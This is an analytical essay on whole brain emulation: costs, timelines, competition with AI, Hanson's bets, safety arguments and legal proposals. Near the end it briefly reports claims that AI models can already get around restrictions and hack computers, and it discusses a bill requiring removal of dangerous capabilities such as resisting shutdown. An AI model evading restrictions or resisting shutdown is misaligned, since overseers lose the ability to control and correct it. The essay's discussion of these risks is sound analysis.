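AI already speeds up parts of emulation research, especially neuron tracing. Schons doubts that it will shorten the whole project nearly as much. Emulation takes dozens of steps that depend on one another, and many involve cutting, soaking or growing living tissue at a pace set by the chemistry. Much of the skill also comes from years of laboratory practice. New findings could add work too, for instance if researchers learned that they had to label hundreds of kinds of molecule in each neuron rather than a few.

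The memo asks how much of this would remain if very capable AI arrived tomorrow. It assumes that AI could do all the tracing and design the experiments, so that only physical work took time:

| Step | Shortest time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3 months | 12 months |
| Scan, emulate and test a mouse | 2 months | 4 months |
| Scan a human brain | 2 months | 4 months |
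| Total | 7 months | 20 months |

The steps have to happen mostly in order. A mouse emulation would mean little until researchers knew the rules its neurons follow, and nobody should destroy a human brain to scan it before the method had worked in mice. The first step is slow because neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature, and researchers would need at least one batch to work out the rules and another to check them. Good enough simulations might replace most, but not all, of these experiments.

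The memo puts the best case at about six months, slightly less than the sum of its shortest times, and says the work could easily take over a year. The best case assumes that everything succeeds on the first attempt and that someone spends about $10 billion on equipment. Scanning a human brain in three months instead of a year would raise the number of fast microscopes needed from about 16,000 to about 64,000, and manufacturers now make only a few hundred comparable ones a year. A careful team might also want to test the method on monkeys first, and would need time to check whether an emulation still behaved normally after months of learning.

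A much more intelligent AI is unlikely to find a shortcut, according to the memo, because no known signal could carry petabytes of detail out of a living brain without damaging it. This argument covers only known methods, but a new one would still need testing on animals.

Emulation research done before human-level AI would save little of this time. If human-level AI is ten years away, the memo's guess is that everything the field does until then will shorten the later work by about two months. AI would redo most of the thinking faster, and an early scan of a mouse brain might omit a measurement that later turned out to be essential.

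Fast progress in AI could therefore bring ems sooner while making it less likely that they come first. If human-level AI arrived in 2034 and ems followed three years later, ems would exist well before Schons's optimistic date. But Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will clearly surpass the top human geniuses in 90% of fields within a year of reaching human level, and a 50% chance within four years. So even if the first ems were copies of brilliant people, AI might already be better than them at nearly everything.

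## Whether ems could compete with AI for work

Ems that arrived after human-level AI could still find work if they cost less than AI or did some jobs better. Unlike biological humans, though, they would compete with AI for computer chips. A person who is worse than AI at every job may still be worth hiring at a low enough wage, because nobody can use a human brain to run AI. But the owner of the chips that run an em could run AI on them instead. To get a job, an em would have to earn more per chip than AI would, so its chances depend heavily on how many chips it needs.

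### What an em would cost to run

In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder works out an em's running cost from a brain model in the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. The model divides each neuron into five segments and lets synapses strengthen or weaken briefly with use. A computer updates every part 10,000 times a second. For 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the arithmetic operations needed each second are

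$$\text{neurons: } 8.6\times10^{10} \times 3.45\times10^{6} \approx 3\times10^{17},$$
$$\text{synapses: } 1.7\times10^{14} \times 8\times10^{4} \approx 1.4\times10^{19}.$$

The synapses account for 98% of the computation. An H100, a chip that Nvidia designed for AI, can do about $6.7\times10^{13}$ of these operations a second, so the arithmetic alone would take about 209,000 chips. H100s do AI calculations much faster with special circuits that multiply large blocks of numbers, but a brain model is too irregular to use those circuits.

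Fetching the data is an even bigger problem. If each synapse takes 16 bytes, the chips would have to read about 27 exabytes (27 billion gigabytes) from memory every second. They would spend most of their time waiting for data, which raises the number of chips needed to between 400,000 and a million.

Nearly all of this computation is wasted, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second and more than 99.9% of the updates happen when there is no spike to process. A better program waits until a spike arrives at a synapse, then calculates how the synapse has changed since the last one, which takes about 100 operations. At one spike a second, each synapse needs 100 operations a second instead of 80,000. The whole model runs only 10 to 50 times faster, because the neurons still need constant updates and passing spikes between chips takes time. Storing numbers with fewer digits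 doubles the speed again.

After these savings, memory sets the limit. An em needs plasticity to do a job, and plasticity roughly doubles the data for each synapse. Even with shorter numbers, the em's state comes to about 3.5 petabytes, and all of it has to stay in the chips' fast memory whether or not the synapses are active. Each H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the em needs

$$\frac{3.5\times10^{15}}{8\times10^{10}} \approx 44{,}000 \text{ chips}.$$

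The memo rounds this to 40,000 H100s. Deleting the weakest synapses could reduce it to about 20,000, the memo's central estimate, or 10,000 in the best case. Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so the em would cost about $40,000 an hour to run, with a range of $20,000 to $80,000.

### How fast it could think

An em running at human speed goes through 10,000 steps a second, so each step lasts 100 microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. According to the memo, the em could run at up to five times human speed. At ten times, each step would last 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons. At 100 times, a step would last one microsecond, about the time it takes to send one message between chips, so adding chips wouldn't help.

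Even five times human speed looks optimistic on the memo's own figures, and one to three times seems more realistic. At five times, with each neuron spiking once a second, the chips would have to move about 54 petabytes of synapse data a second. In theory, 20,000 H100s can move 60 petabytes a second, but by the memo's estimate they would reach only 10 to 30% of that, because the data are so scattered. Deleting weak synapses would cut the traffic by less than half.

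Hanson's typical em runs 1,000 times faster than a human, which this kind of computer can't do. That speed would require hardware with memory and processing much closer together, as they are in the brain. Without such hardware, his forecasts of dense em cities and of ems gaining centuries of experience in a few months would not hold, although an em running at human speed could still take someone's job.

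### Which assumptions matter most

The price depends mainly on how much memory a synapse needs and how many synapses an em can lose without becoming someone else. Deleting weak synapses could save 50% to 90% of the memory, according to a guess in the memo, but nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model. Simpler neurons would hardly help, because they save processing power, and the em already has more of that than it needs.

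The memo's estimate also depends on running the em on AI chips. The em would need only about 5,000 of them for processing, and the rest for their memory. Zanichelli and colleagues also identify memory and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains, and they recommend designing computers around these limits. Such a computer could be several times cheaper, but not thousands of times cheaper, because 5,000 chips would cost $10,000 an hour even if memory were free.

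Electricity is another limit. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them could draw 14 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for a human brain. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the em's electricity would cost almost $1,000 an hour, even if the chips were free.

### An em, a lawyer and a language model

The memo compares an em with a senior professional who costs $200 an hour. At one to five times human speed, an hour of the em's thinking costs between $8,000 and $40,000, or 40 to 200 times as much. Someone who earned $24 million a year for 3,000 hours of work would cost $8,000 an hour, so even at the lower price ems could compete only with the best-paid people in the world.

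AI is a much tougher competitor. At the memo's prices of $10 to $30 per million tokens (word fragments), a language model can write a 2,000-word document for less than 10 cents. An em that took three hours to write it would cost $120,000, over a million times as much. The real difference is smaller, because a model may need several attempts and someone has to check the result.

Counting chips gives a fairer comparison. The 20,000 chips that run one em could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, or about 200 copies if future models are much larger. The owner of the chips would prefer the em only if its work were worth more than the work of all those copies together, which is hard to imagine for anything AI can do at all.

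The supply of chips would also keep early ems rare. The memo forecasts that the world will have AI chips equal to about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If those chips ran only ems, they could run about 2,000. One per cent of the chips could run 20.

### How long until ems became cheap

Suppose ems have to cost $20 an hour to compete for ordinary jobs. Their price would have to fall 2,000-fold, which is 11 halvings. If hardware kept improving at the pace Thompson and colleagues found for AI (45-fold in nine years), the price would halve every 1.6 years or so:

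| Price per hour | What ems could do at that price | Fall needed | Halvings | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | Match a senior professional | 200-fold | 7.6 | 13 |
| $20 | Compete for ordinary jobs in rich countries | 2,000-fold | 11 | 18 |
| $4.15 | Undercut the world's average worker | 9,600-fold | 13.2 | 22 |
| $0.84 | Outnumber humans, on today's total wages | 48,000-fold | 15.5 | 25 |

The last two prices come from the earlier estimates of how many ems the world could pay for. If prices halved every two years, as Hanson assumed in his growth model, reaching $20 would take 22 years. Running ems at five times human speed would save about four years, while paying for an ordinary em's rest would require one more halving in the first two rows. A larger uncertainty is that these rates are for processing power, and memory may not get cheaper as quickly.

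So an em's price depends heavily on when ems arrive. If AI helped researchers make the first one in 2037, 11 years of falling prices at the faster rate would leave it costing nearly $400 an hour. If the first one came in 2048, close to Schons's optimistic date, it might cost between $4 and $20 an hour from the start. The $40,000 estimate is therefore good evidence against an em economy soon after human-level AI, but weak evidence against one around mid-century.

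AI will also get cheaper in the meantime, and so far its cost has fallen much faster. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 2,000-fold fall takes about three years. Hardware improves only about 1.5-fold a year, so the remaining factor of more than eight must come from other savings, such as better software and smaller models.

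A faithful em can use only some of those savings, because it has to follow the same rules as the brain. If both trends lasted, ems would become about eight times more expensive relative to AI every year, even as their price fell. The AI trend surely can't last for decades, and it is based on test scores rather than finished work. But AI already has a large lead, and ems would need another source of savings to catch up.

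### Simplified ems

The obvious option is to leave out most of the brain's detail. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways to estimate how much computing would be enough to do everything a brain can do. One way is to estimate how many operations it takes to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to do its tasks. Another uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit. Carlsmith thinks that $10^{15}$ operations a second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than $10^{21}$.

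His central figure is about 1/14,000 of the computing power that the full brain model needs, and 1/600 of what the memo's streamlined version needs. Fifteen H100s could meet his figure with ordinary arithmetic for $30 an hour. If the software suited the H100's AI circuits, one chip could do it for about $2 an hour.

These prices would make ems competitive with people, but Carlsmith estimates what it takes to match the brain's abilities, not to preserve one person's memories and habits. He also assumes enough memory, which the em lacks. AI developers can look for the same efficient software without having to make it behave like a particular person.

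Engineers could try to reach such savings by distillation, training a small neural network to imitate a larger model, in this case the em. The network would have plenty of data if it could learn from the spikes in each region of the em's brain, but training would take far longer if it could learn only from what the em said and did.

According to the memo, distillation would probably work fairly well for predicting the next few seconds of a person's behaviour, but it is much less certain that a distilled em's beliefs and memories would develop over months or years as the original's would. To teach the network how they develop, engineers might have to run the full em through a year of experience. At $40,000 an hour, that would cost $350 million, or $350 per copy if a million copies were made. Distillation could therefore be affordable even if the full em were very expensive to run. The harder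 problems are whether the result would still resemble the person, and whether anyone should put a mind through years of life to produce training data.

In the survey's terms, a distilled em would be a simulation, somewhat like the language model trained on a diary but with far better data. An employer might not mind, but one who didn't need a faithful copy would have little reason to want a copy of a person at all. According to the memo, even a distilled em would inherit the brain's inefficiencies, because evolution was limited to slow chemistry and much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with abstract thought.

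### Hanson's case that ems would keep their jobs

Hanson argues the opposite in an Overcoming Bias post written after *The Age of Em* came out. He points out that new technologies often fail to replace old ones completely. People still walk although they have cars and trains, and builders still use wood although they have steel. Asphalt, though, has taken over nearly all road traffic from gravel. In his view, an old technology lasts if the new one's advantage varies a lot between uses, relative to its average size.

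A simple model makes this precise. Suppose AI's cost advantage over ems, for work of equal quality, follows a bell curve when measured in factors of ten, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Ems are then cheaper for a share $\Phi(-m/s)$ of tasks, where $\Phi$ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to that point. In the table, a 10-fold spread means that AI's advantage on about two thirds of tasks lies within a factor of ten of the typical one:

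| AI's typical advantage | 10-fold spread | 100-fold spread | 1,000-fold spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times cheaper | 16% | 31% | 37% |
| 1,000 times cheaper | 0.1% | 7% | 16% |
| 100,000 times cheaper | almost none | 0.6% | 5% |

If AI were usually far cheaper than ems, ems could keep a useful share of the work only if AI did some of it extremely badly.

Hanson expects mental work to vary that much. He accepts that computers might still displace biological humans quickly, because hardware keeps improving and brains don't. But ems would run on the same hardware as AI, so AI wouldn't have that advantage over them. He expects ems to win back many jobs that people had recently lost to computers.

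He added that the brain's software is unusually well integrated. Programmers build ordinary software from separate modules, which makes it quicker to write but causes it to "rot", or become harder to change as it ages. He therefore expected that, for a long time, matching brains at what they do best would take unrealistically large investments in artificial software. He also thought it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to invent human-level AI suddenly through a few key insights.

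In the same post, he quotes his book's estimate of at least a 5% chance that its analysis would be useful, which doesn't assume that ems arrive first. He has also put this chance at 10%. He now raises it to 80% and offers to bet at even odds that, soon after ems become as cheap as the median human worker, there will be a period when they earn more than some percentage of world income and the book is a good guide to their world.

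This claim is weaker than it sounds. Hanson counts time only from when ems become cheap, so the claim doesn't cover futures in which they never do. He leaves the percentage open, but says the scenario would still be fairly relevant if ems earned 10% of world income. At today's world output, 10% would pay for about 60 million ems at $20 an hour, which is less than 1% of the human population. A future could therefore meet his standard with far fewer ems than people.

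### How his premises have held up

AI's abilities vary, as Hanson expected. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect the US occupations most exposed to AI to shrink by 17.2% by 2035 and the least exposed to grow by 4.6%, according to the site's *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. They expect total employment to fall by about 3%, while the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of about 3%. These forecasts are much closer to the gradual change Hanson expected than to a sudden takeover of all work.

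But ems could compete only in jobs that they would do well and AI does badly. Jobs that are hard to automate because they take skilled hands don't favour ems, since an em would need a robot body just as AI does. AI is also less like a collection of specialised tools than Hanson expected. The same language model can now write software, summarise contracts and answer questions about physics, so there are probably fewer large areas of work that ems could do and AI couldn't.

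The argument about shared hardware is right in principle, but sharing hardware helps ems less than he thought. An em can run on AI chips, but it can't use their best circuits and needs over a thousand times as many chips as a current AI model. Sharing hardware removes AI's advantage over biological brains only if ems and AI use the hardware about equally well.

His view of brain software has held up worst. A language model isn't a set of separate modules, and its maker can train a new one instead of patching the old one. AI companies have also made the kind of investment he thought unrealistic. He was right that no single team would suddenly invent human-level AI, but steady progress by many teams could leave ems with just as little work.

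The 80% estimate is therefore hard to defend now, even as a claim about what happens once ems are cheap. But Hanson was still giving talks on the scenario in 2026, including one at a meeting in Puerto Rico.

### Hanson's bets

Hanson has bet on ems at least twice. His bet with Joshua Fox is to be settled when human-level machines first control more computing power than biological humans do, counting each human brain as a computer. If emulations control more of the machines' share than other AI does, Fox pays Hanson whatever $3,000 invested in a US stock index fund would be worth by then. If other AI controls more, Hanson pays Fox the same amount. The bet is void if its terms stop making sense.

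Hanson took his side because he thinks people rarely rebuild a complex system from scratch when they can adapt one that already works. His examples include cities, languages and legal codes, whose many details people have adjusted over time to fit one another. The human mind is at least as intricate, and the economy has adapted to it. But language models also learn much of that detail from text.

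The Fox bet could be settled fairly soon. At Carlsmith's estimate of $10^{15}$ operations a second per brain, 8.2 billion human brains do about $8\times10^{24}$ a second. The memo's forecast for the end of 2026 is 40 million H100-equivalents, which can do about $4\times10^{22}$ a second of the simpler operations AI uses, or half a per cent as much. If AI computing keeps doubling every seven months, it would match human brains less than five years later. This estimate is rough because the bet counts a different kind of operation and the AI would also have to be human-level. But people will probably not have an em by then, so Fox seems likely to win.

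Hanson made his other bet with Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, on whether ems will come before "de novo AGI", meaning human-level AI that isn't copied from a brain. Barnett posted the Metaculus question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, and in autumn 2024 its 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance. On a broader Metaculus question, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), 434 forecasters gave emulation a 1% chance in October 2025. The two groups probably overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were separate.

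Neither ems nor AI has taken over most work yet. Nobody has made an em, and AI is not yet able to do nearly all paid mental work. There is also little sign of machines taking over human jobs. Calculated Risk's *Question 4 for 2026* (2025) reports that 62.5% of working-age Americans had a job or were looking for one in November 2025, the same as a year earlier. Hanson's insurance plan treats a fall below 10% as the sign that machines have taken most jobs. In June 2026, the median forecast for that on Metaculus' *When will the US labor force participation rate fall below 10%?* was March 2072, with a range from 2043 to 2197. That is decades after many forecasts for human-level AI. One possible reason is that the rate counts people who are looking for work, so it could stay high for years after the jobs had gone.

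### Jobs that require a human

Some work may stay with people because customers want a person to do it. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, names the "relational sector", where part of what customers pay for is contact with another person, as one candidate for what will stay scarce. Restrepo also expects that some work may be left entirely to humans, if economic growth doesn't depend on it.

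Whether ems could do such work depends on whether customers would accept them as human. Hanson offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that a survey would show people see ems as human. Caplan, who expects people to treat ems like video game characters, turned him down on his blog, Bet On It. He said he puts little trust in any single academic paper on such a strange topic, and he disagreed with Hanson's reading of the research behind the bet. They were arguing about how owners would treat ems, but their disagreement matters more now, because if Caplan is right, ems would be shut out of the jobs that AI couldn't take.

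Customers may also care less about human contact than they expect. A commenter on Hanson's post observes that people use cash machines even though bank clerks had relationships with their customers and the machines don't. A customer willing to accept an em because it was warm and remembered their last conversation might accept AI for the same reasons. Ems would have an advantage only with customers who insisted on a mind that had once been human but not on a living body.

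The price of ems would further limit their use. In Restrepo's model, a person's wage can't rise above the cost of the computing needed to reproduce their work. If reproducing the work required an em, that limit would be $8,000 to $40,000 an hour on today's hardware, so ems would barely affect what a human nurse or teacher could charge until their price fell to the level of ordinary wages.

Ems would probably compete best in work where customers want a particular person. A company might pay to keep its founder's judgement after the founder died, or a singer's fans might want new songs from her em. AI could imitate either, but some customers would pay extra for the person's own mind, even if AI were much cheaper. However, very few people are worth thousands of dollars an hour to anyone, and customers would hardly pay as much for a famous singer's millionth copy as for her first.

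## Choosing emulation over AI, and rules that could block ems

Without government intervention, employers would probably choose AI over ems. Governments could ban advanced AI, which would remove the ems' main competitor, or they could ban scanning or copying people, which could keep ems rare even if they were cheap.

### Why some people would prefer ems

Some of the interest in emulation comes from fear of AI. Schons took up the subject hoping that AI would share more human values if researchers could transfer thought and behaviour into it directly from human brains. He is now less sure of this because AI has advanced so fast.

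*Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, summarises three reasons he considers why ems might be safer than AI. People already know a lot about how human minds behave. Ems would inherit human values from the people they were copied from. And the change might be slower, perhaps because ems would be faster and more numerous than people but not much cleverer.

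He has doubts about all three. Nobody knows how an em would behave once engineers had altered its mind, whereas they can design AI to be easy to understand. Copying a person's values may take a more accurate emulation than copying their job skills, so a company could make an em that worked well but didn't share the original's values. People are also often unkind, so human values are not an ideal standard. A slower change would leave more time to prevent disasters, but many rival powers would also be more likely to emerge, which Bostrom considers dangerous.

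*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* is more optimistic about a finished em. It argues that a true em would be a mostly safe form of human-level AI, and might make itself more intelligent and then stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. The essay accepts that such an em would be very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity. It objects instead to the research, which could help AI developers before it produces an em. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Koene and Sandberg expect the research to help AI developers less, because researchers could copy a brain without understanding its algorithms.

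### How a copy could go wrong

Small chemical changes can noticeably alter a person. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* notes that common antidepressants change how people process emotions, and that a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how they think. Yet people who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can still think and speak. An em might therefore talk sensibly even if errors in its plasticity had changed its personality. djbinder, who wrote the memo, thinks that scanning someone could easily produce an em who is "effectively drunk or insane".

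An obviously disturbed em would be easy to notice, but a subtle change in character might not be, and it would do more harm to safety than to most work. An em lawyer who had become a little more reckless might still draft good contracts, but a plan to give power to copies of trustworthy people depends on the copies keeping the traits that made those people trustworthy.

Machine learning could hide such errors. If researchers don't know how part of the brain works, they can train a program to fill the gap. According to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the result might behave like the person for 30 seconds and then gradually diverge, because it would learn in ways no human does. It's also easier to train a program to be useful than to train it to be useful in the way a human is.

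Even a perfect copy of a person might not be safe, because human honesty hasn't been tested in someone running as thousands of copies with power over everyone else. Djbinder also argues that AI developers can see more of what happens inside their models than anyone can see inside a person, and can test the models far more. But this doesn't make AI safe. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reports that two US lawmakers, announcing a bill to restrict AI, said that models could already get around restrictions and hack into computers.

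A more modest proposal is to study an em as a working example of human values. Djbinder replies that researchers can already interview living people, and that language models have learned a lot about human values from what people have written. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* suggests mapping the parts of the brain behind innate drives such as compassion and loneliness. These parts contain a few thousand groups of neurons, and laboratories carefully study about ten more each year. At that rate, the work would take centuries, but a wiring map could show researchers which groups to study first. AI developers could use the results without anyone making an em.

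### Facing AI later

Making ems first would not remove the risk from AI, because ems could build AI themselves. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on work with Shulman, Salamon says that emulation is not a stable end point but might help people build safe AI. Bostrom gives some reasons why it might. Ems would be fast and numerous, so new AI would have less of an advantage over them than over biological humans. Whoever developed emulation first might also have a long enough lead to build AI carefully.

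Suppose the risk of catastrophe is $r$ if AI comes first. If ems come first, let $r_1$ be the risk from their arrival and $r_2$ the risk when they later build AI. Emulation first is safer only if

$$r_1 + (1-r_1)\,r_2 < r .$$

If $r$ were 20% and $r_1$ were 5%, ems would have to reduce the later risk to below 15.8%. Nobody knows these numbers. Bostrom thinks the first change would probably be safer with emulation than with AI, but he isn't sure the two changes together would be safer. He thinks the case for promoting emulation is stronger if the two technologies are likely to arrive at about the same time, but current forecasts put them decades apart.

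Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. The estimates of running costs support this. An em made today would be far too expensive for ordinary jobs, but if the first em were made in 2048, it might be cheap enough almost immediately.

Eckersley and Sandberg also argue, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would be more ems at the start. Much of the remaining risk depends on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time, but ems are more likely to destabilise relations between countries if that time is easy to steal. Whether researchers should publish their methods and software also depends on security. Eckersley and Sandberg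 tentatively favour publishing because they see some reasons to expect computers to be secure enough.

### What a halt to AI would change

According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, ems could affect the arrival of advanced AI only if governments halted AI development. Without a halt, better and cheaper AI would be available before ems, and nobody would wait for a copy of a trusted person.

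The memo's calculation starts with a worldwide halt that has the same chance $h$ of collapsing each month. Researchers need $T$ months to make ems, and earlier funding has saved them $D$ months. Without it, they would have needed $T+D$ months, so the funding makes a difference only if the halt lasts $T$ months and then collapses within the next $D$. The chance of that is

$$e^{-hT} - e^{-h(T+D)} \approx hD\,e^{-hT} .$$

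This is largest when $h = 1/T$, which means that halts last on average exactly as long as the work takes. Its value is then $D/(eT)$. The memo assumes that the work takes 12 months with help from human-level AI, and that $100 million spent beforehand saves 0.3 months. So the funding raises the chance of finishing in time by at most

$$\frac{0.3}{2.718 \times 12} \approx 0.9\% .$$

Other halts give even less:

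| Average length of a halt | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Gain from saving 0.3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.9% |
| 4 years | 78% | 0.5% |
| 20 years | 95% | 0.1% |

A short halt would probably collapse before the ems were ready, and a long one would leave enough time anyway. The memo therefore uses 0.3% as a more realistic gain.

It then puts the chance that copies of trusted people would provide some safety benefit that nothing cheaper could at 10%. If they would, it gives another 10% chance that countries could agree on a halt and keep to it. Together these make a 1% chance of a world that both needs ems and sustains a halt. If having ems in time would cut the risk of catastrophe in that world by 10 percentage points, $100 million spent on emulation now would lower the overall risk by

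$$0.003 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.000003 ,$$

or about one chance in 330,000.

Almost all of this except the algebra is guesswork, and djbinder calls the framework very stylised. If both 10% figures were 30%, the 1% would become 9%, and if both were 3%, it would become about 0.1%. The calculation is useful mainly for showing how many unlikely things would have to happen together.

It also depends on when the halt begins. To make ems within 12 months, researchers would need AI at about human level, so governments would have to stop AI soon after it reached that level. If they stopped it at its present level, emulation might take another 22 years even on Schons's optimistic schedule. But AI would not redo most of the earlier emulation work, so funding that work could save much more time. If the funding saved a year, the greatest possible gain would be $1/(2.718 \times 22)$, or about 1.7%.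 That is nearly twice the memo's figure, but it would require a halt lasting decades.

A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* doubts that anyone could stop basic AI research worldwide. No country bans basic research that might make uranium enrichment cheaper, and the United States tried and failed to restrict exports of an algorithm. The essay's author replies that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay AI considerably, though not forever. That might be long enough if making ems took one year, but probably not if it took 22.

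### Would a ban on advanced AI cover ems?

The most prominent proposal in the United States is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and that the bill is unlikely to pass.

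Whether the bill would cover ems depends partly on its definition of superintelligence, which the sponsors have described in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, included AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. An ordinary em would match human abilities by design. But the bill's press release covers only AI that "exceeds" human abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A single em running at human speed would probably meet neither test, but a faster em or a large group of copies might.

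The bill's ban on systems with "precursor" traits could matter more. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the bill lists six such traits and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, which an em copied from a good AI researcher would have from its first day. Casar has also called for a narrower ban on AI that designs better AI, and that ban could affect the same ems.

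All this assumes that an em counts as an AI system in the first place. US proposals differ on this too:

- *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, includes any artificial system "designed to think or act like a human". That describes an em very well.
- A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, covers advanced AI that developers trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to Congress Docket. Nobody trains an em in this sense. Even if regulators counted everything an em did as training, the memo's streamlined em would take over five years to reach the threshold.

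If the Sanders and Casar bill did cover ems, the new department would supervise the removal of their dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of superintelligent ems. Removing an em's resistance to shutdown could mean editing out a person's wish to stay alive, and destroying an em could mean killing someone. Saad (2025) raises the related worry that making emulations safe for humans could wrong them if they deserve moral consideration.

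If the law exempted ems, a lasting ban on AI would do more than any other policy to bring about Hanson's scenario, because employers would have no cheaper alternative to ems. But a ban that limited hardware would also hold back ems. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), another Sanders bill in the U.S. Senate, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. Existing chips could run the first few ems, but not enough of them to form an em economy.

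### Limits on scanning and copying

The simplest way to prevent ems would be to ban destructive scanning. In many countries, destructively scanning a living person might already count as homicide or assisted suicide, though a separate law might be needed to ban scanning brains preserved after a natural death. Dying people who hoped to continue as ems would have reason to evade a ban, as would companies that wanted a copy of a brilliant worker.

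One permissive country would be enough to defeat a ban on scanning brains. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that a single uploaded brain could become a vast population. A ban would therefore have to prevent every scan, unless other countries also banned running or importing ems. It would work best early on, when a scan might require thousands of microscopes and billions of dollars, and few organisations could do that in secret.

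Limits on copying would have to last much longer. An em who wanted more copies of herself would gain by breaking the limits, and so would any employer who wanted cheaper workers. Inspectors couldn't easily find an extra file on a disk, but they could look for the computers running it. An early em might draw 14 megawatts, which is hard to hide. For ems to outnumber humans, each would have to cost at most 84 cents an hour to run. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, such an em could draw no more than 12 kilowatts, and a warehouse could hold hundreds. So the limits would be easiest to enforce while ems were too expensive to become dominant. Free software for running ems, which Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour, would make enforcement harder.

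A single permissive country could eventually defeat these limits too. Suppose it started with 1% of the world's ems and doubled their number every two years, while all other countries allowed growth of 3% a year. It would have most of the world's ems in under 15 years. Other countries could refuse to buy its ems' work, but they would have to give up cheap services and watch for work resold through middlemen.

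They might do better by controlling the supply of chips. The data centre bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws that protect workers and guard against AI risks, according to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*. A similar rule for ems could prevent a small country from becoming a haven if every major chipmaker's government took part, but a permissive country that made its own chips could ignore it.

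### Minimum wages and ownership

A minimum wage could keep ems from undercutting humans without banning ems. If an em cost $1 an hour to run and worked half the time, a minimum wage of $15 an hour would earn it $65,700 a year, well above its running cost of $8,760. If employers still spent $60 trillion a year on em labour, they could hire about 910 million ems, compared with 6.8 billion at subsistence wages. Humans would then outnumber ems nine to one.

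But ems who couldn't find work at $15 would gladly accept $3, and employers would gladly pay it. Ems and employers could also avoid the minimum wage legally. An em could call itself self-employed and sell finished work for a fixed price, and a company that owned its ems would pay no wages. One permissive country could undercut the minimum for any work that ems could deliver over a network, unless other countries taxed or banned the imports. It couldn't undercut the minimum for nursing or repairs, because these need a robot on site, and local inspectors could check who controlled it.

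Ownership rules would mostly decide who got rich. If the law banned owning ems, investors would lose the profits from slavery and would gain by moving their ems abroad. But there might be just as many ems, since free ems could still pay for copies.

The law could instead give each person the sole right to copy their own mind. This would give people legal protection from theft, but it would not keep ems rare unless nearly all the best workers refused to make copies, since copies of a few willing people could do the work. A rival company would gain by stealing an em it couldn't hire, and a country that ignored the law could become a haven for stolen minds, as some countries have been for pirated films, so good computer security would be more useful than a court order.

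### Votes and the right to exist

If each copy had a vote, anyone could buy an election by running enough copies. At $1 an hour, running a million copies for one day would cost $24 million. At the $40,000 an hour estimated for early ems, it would cost $960 billion, so the problem would appear only as ems became cheap. A country could give each clan a single vote, or give ems no vote at all. Large clans and the politicians they supported would gain most from evading such a rule, perhaps by registering copies as unrelated people.

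Voting rules are the only ones that a permissive country could not undermine elsewhere, because each country decides who votes in its own elections. But denying ems the vote would protect only human political power. Ems could still do most of the work, and a government that depended on them for taxes and defence might find it hard to deny them the vote for long.

Legal personhood could help ems spread or hold them back. If ems could own property, sign contracts and borrow, they could pay for their own copies, as Hanson's lawyer does. But a right not to be deleted would make copying more expensive. If anyone who made a copy had to fund it forever at $1 an hour, they would have to set aside about $175,000 at 5% interest. Few employers would pay that for a copy needed for only an hour.

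They would have a strong incentive to look for a loophole, and an easy one would be to slow the copy down after it finishes its work. At a thousandth of human speed, the copy would need only $175. The law would therefore have to guarantee a minimum speed as well as continued existence. Even then, an employer could run its short-lived copies in a country without the rule and import only their work.
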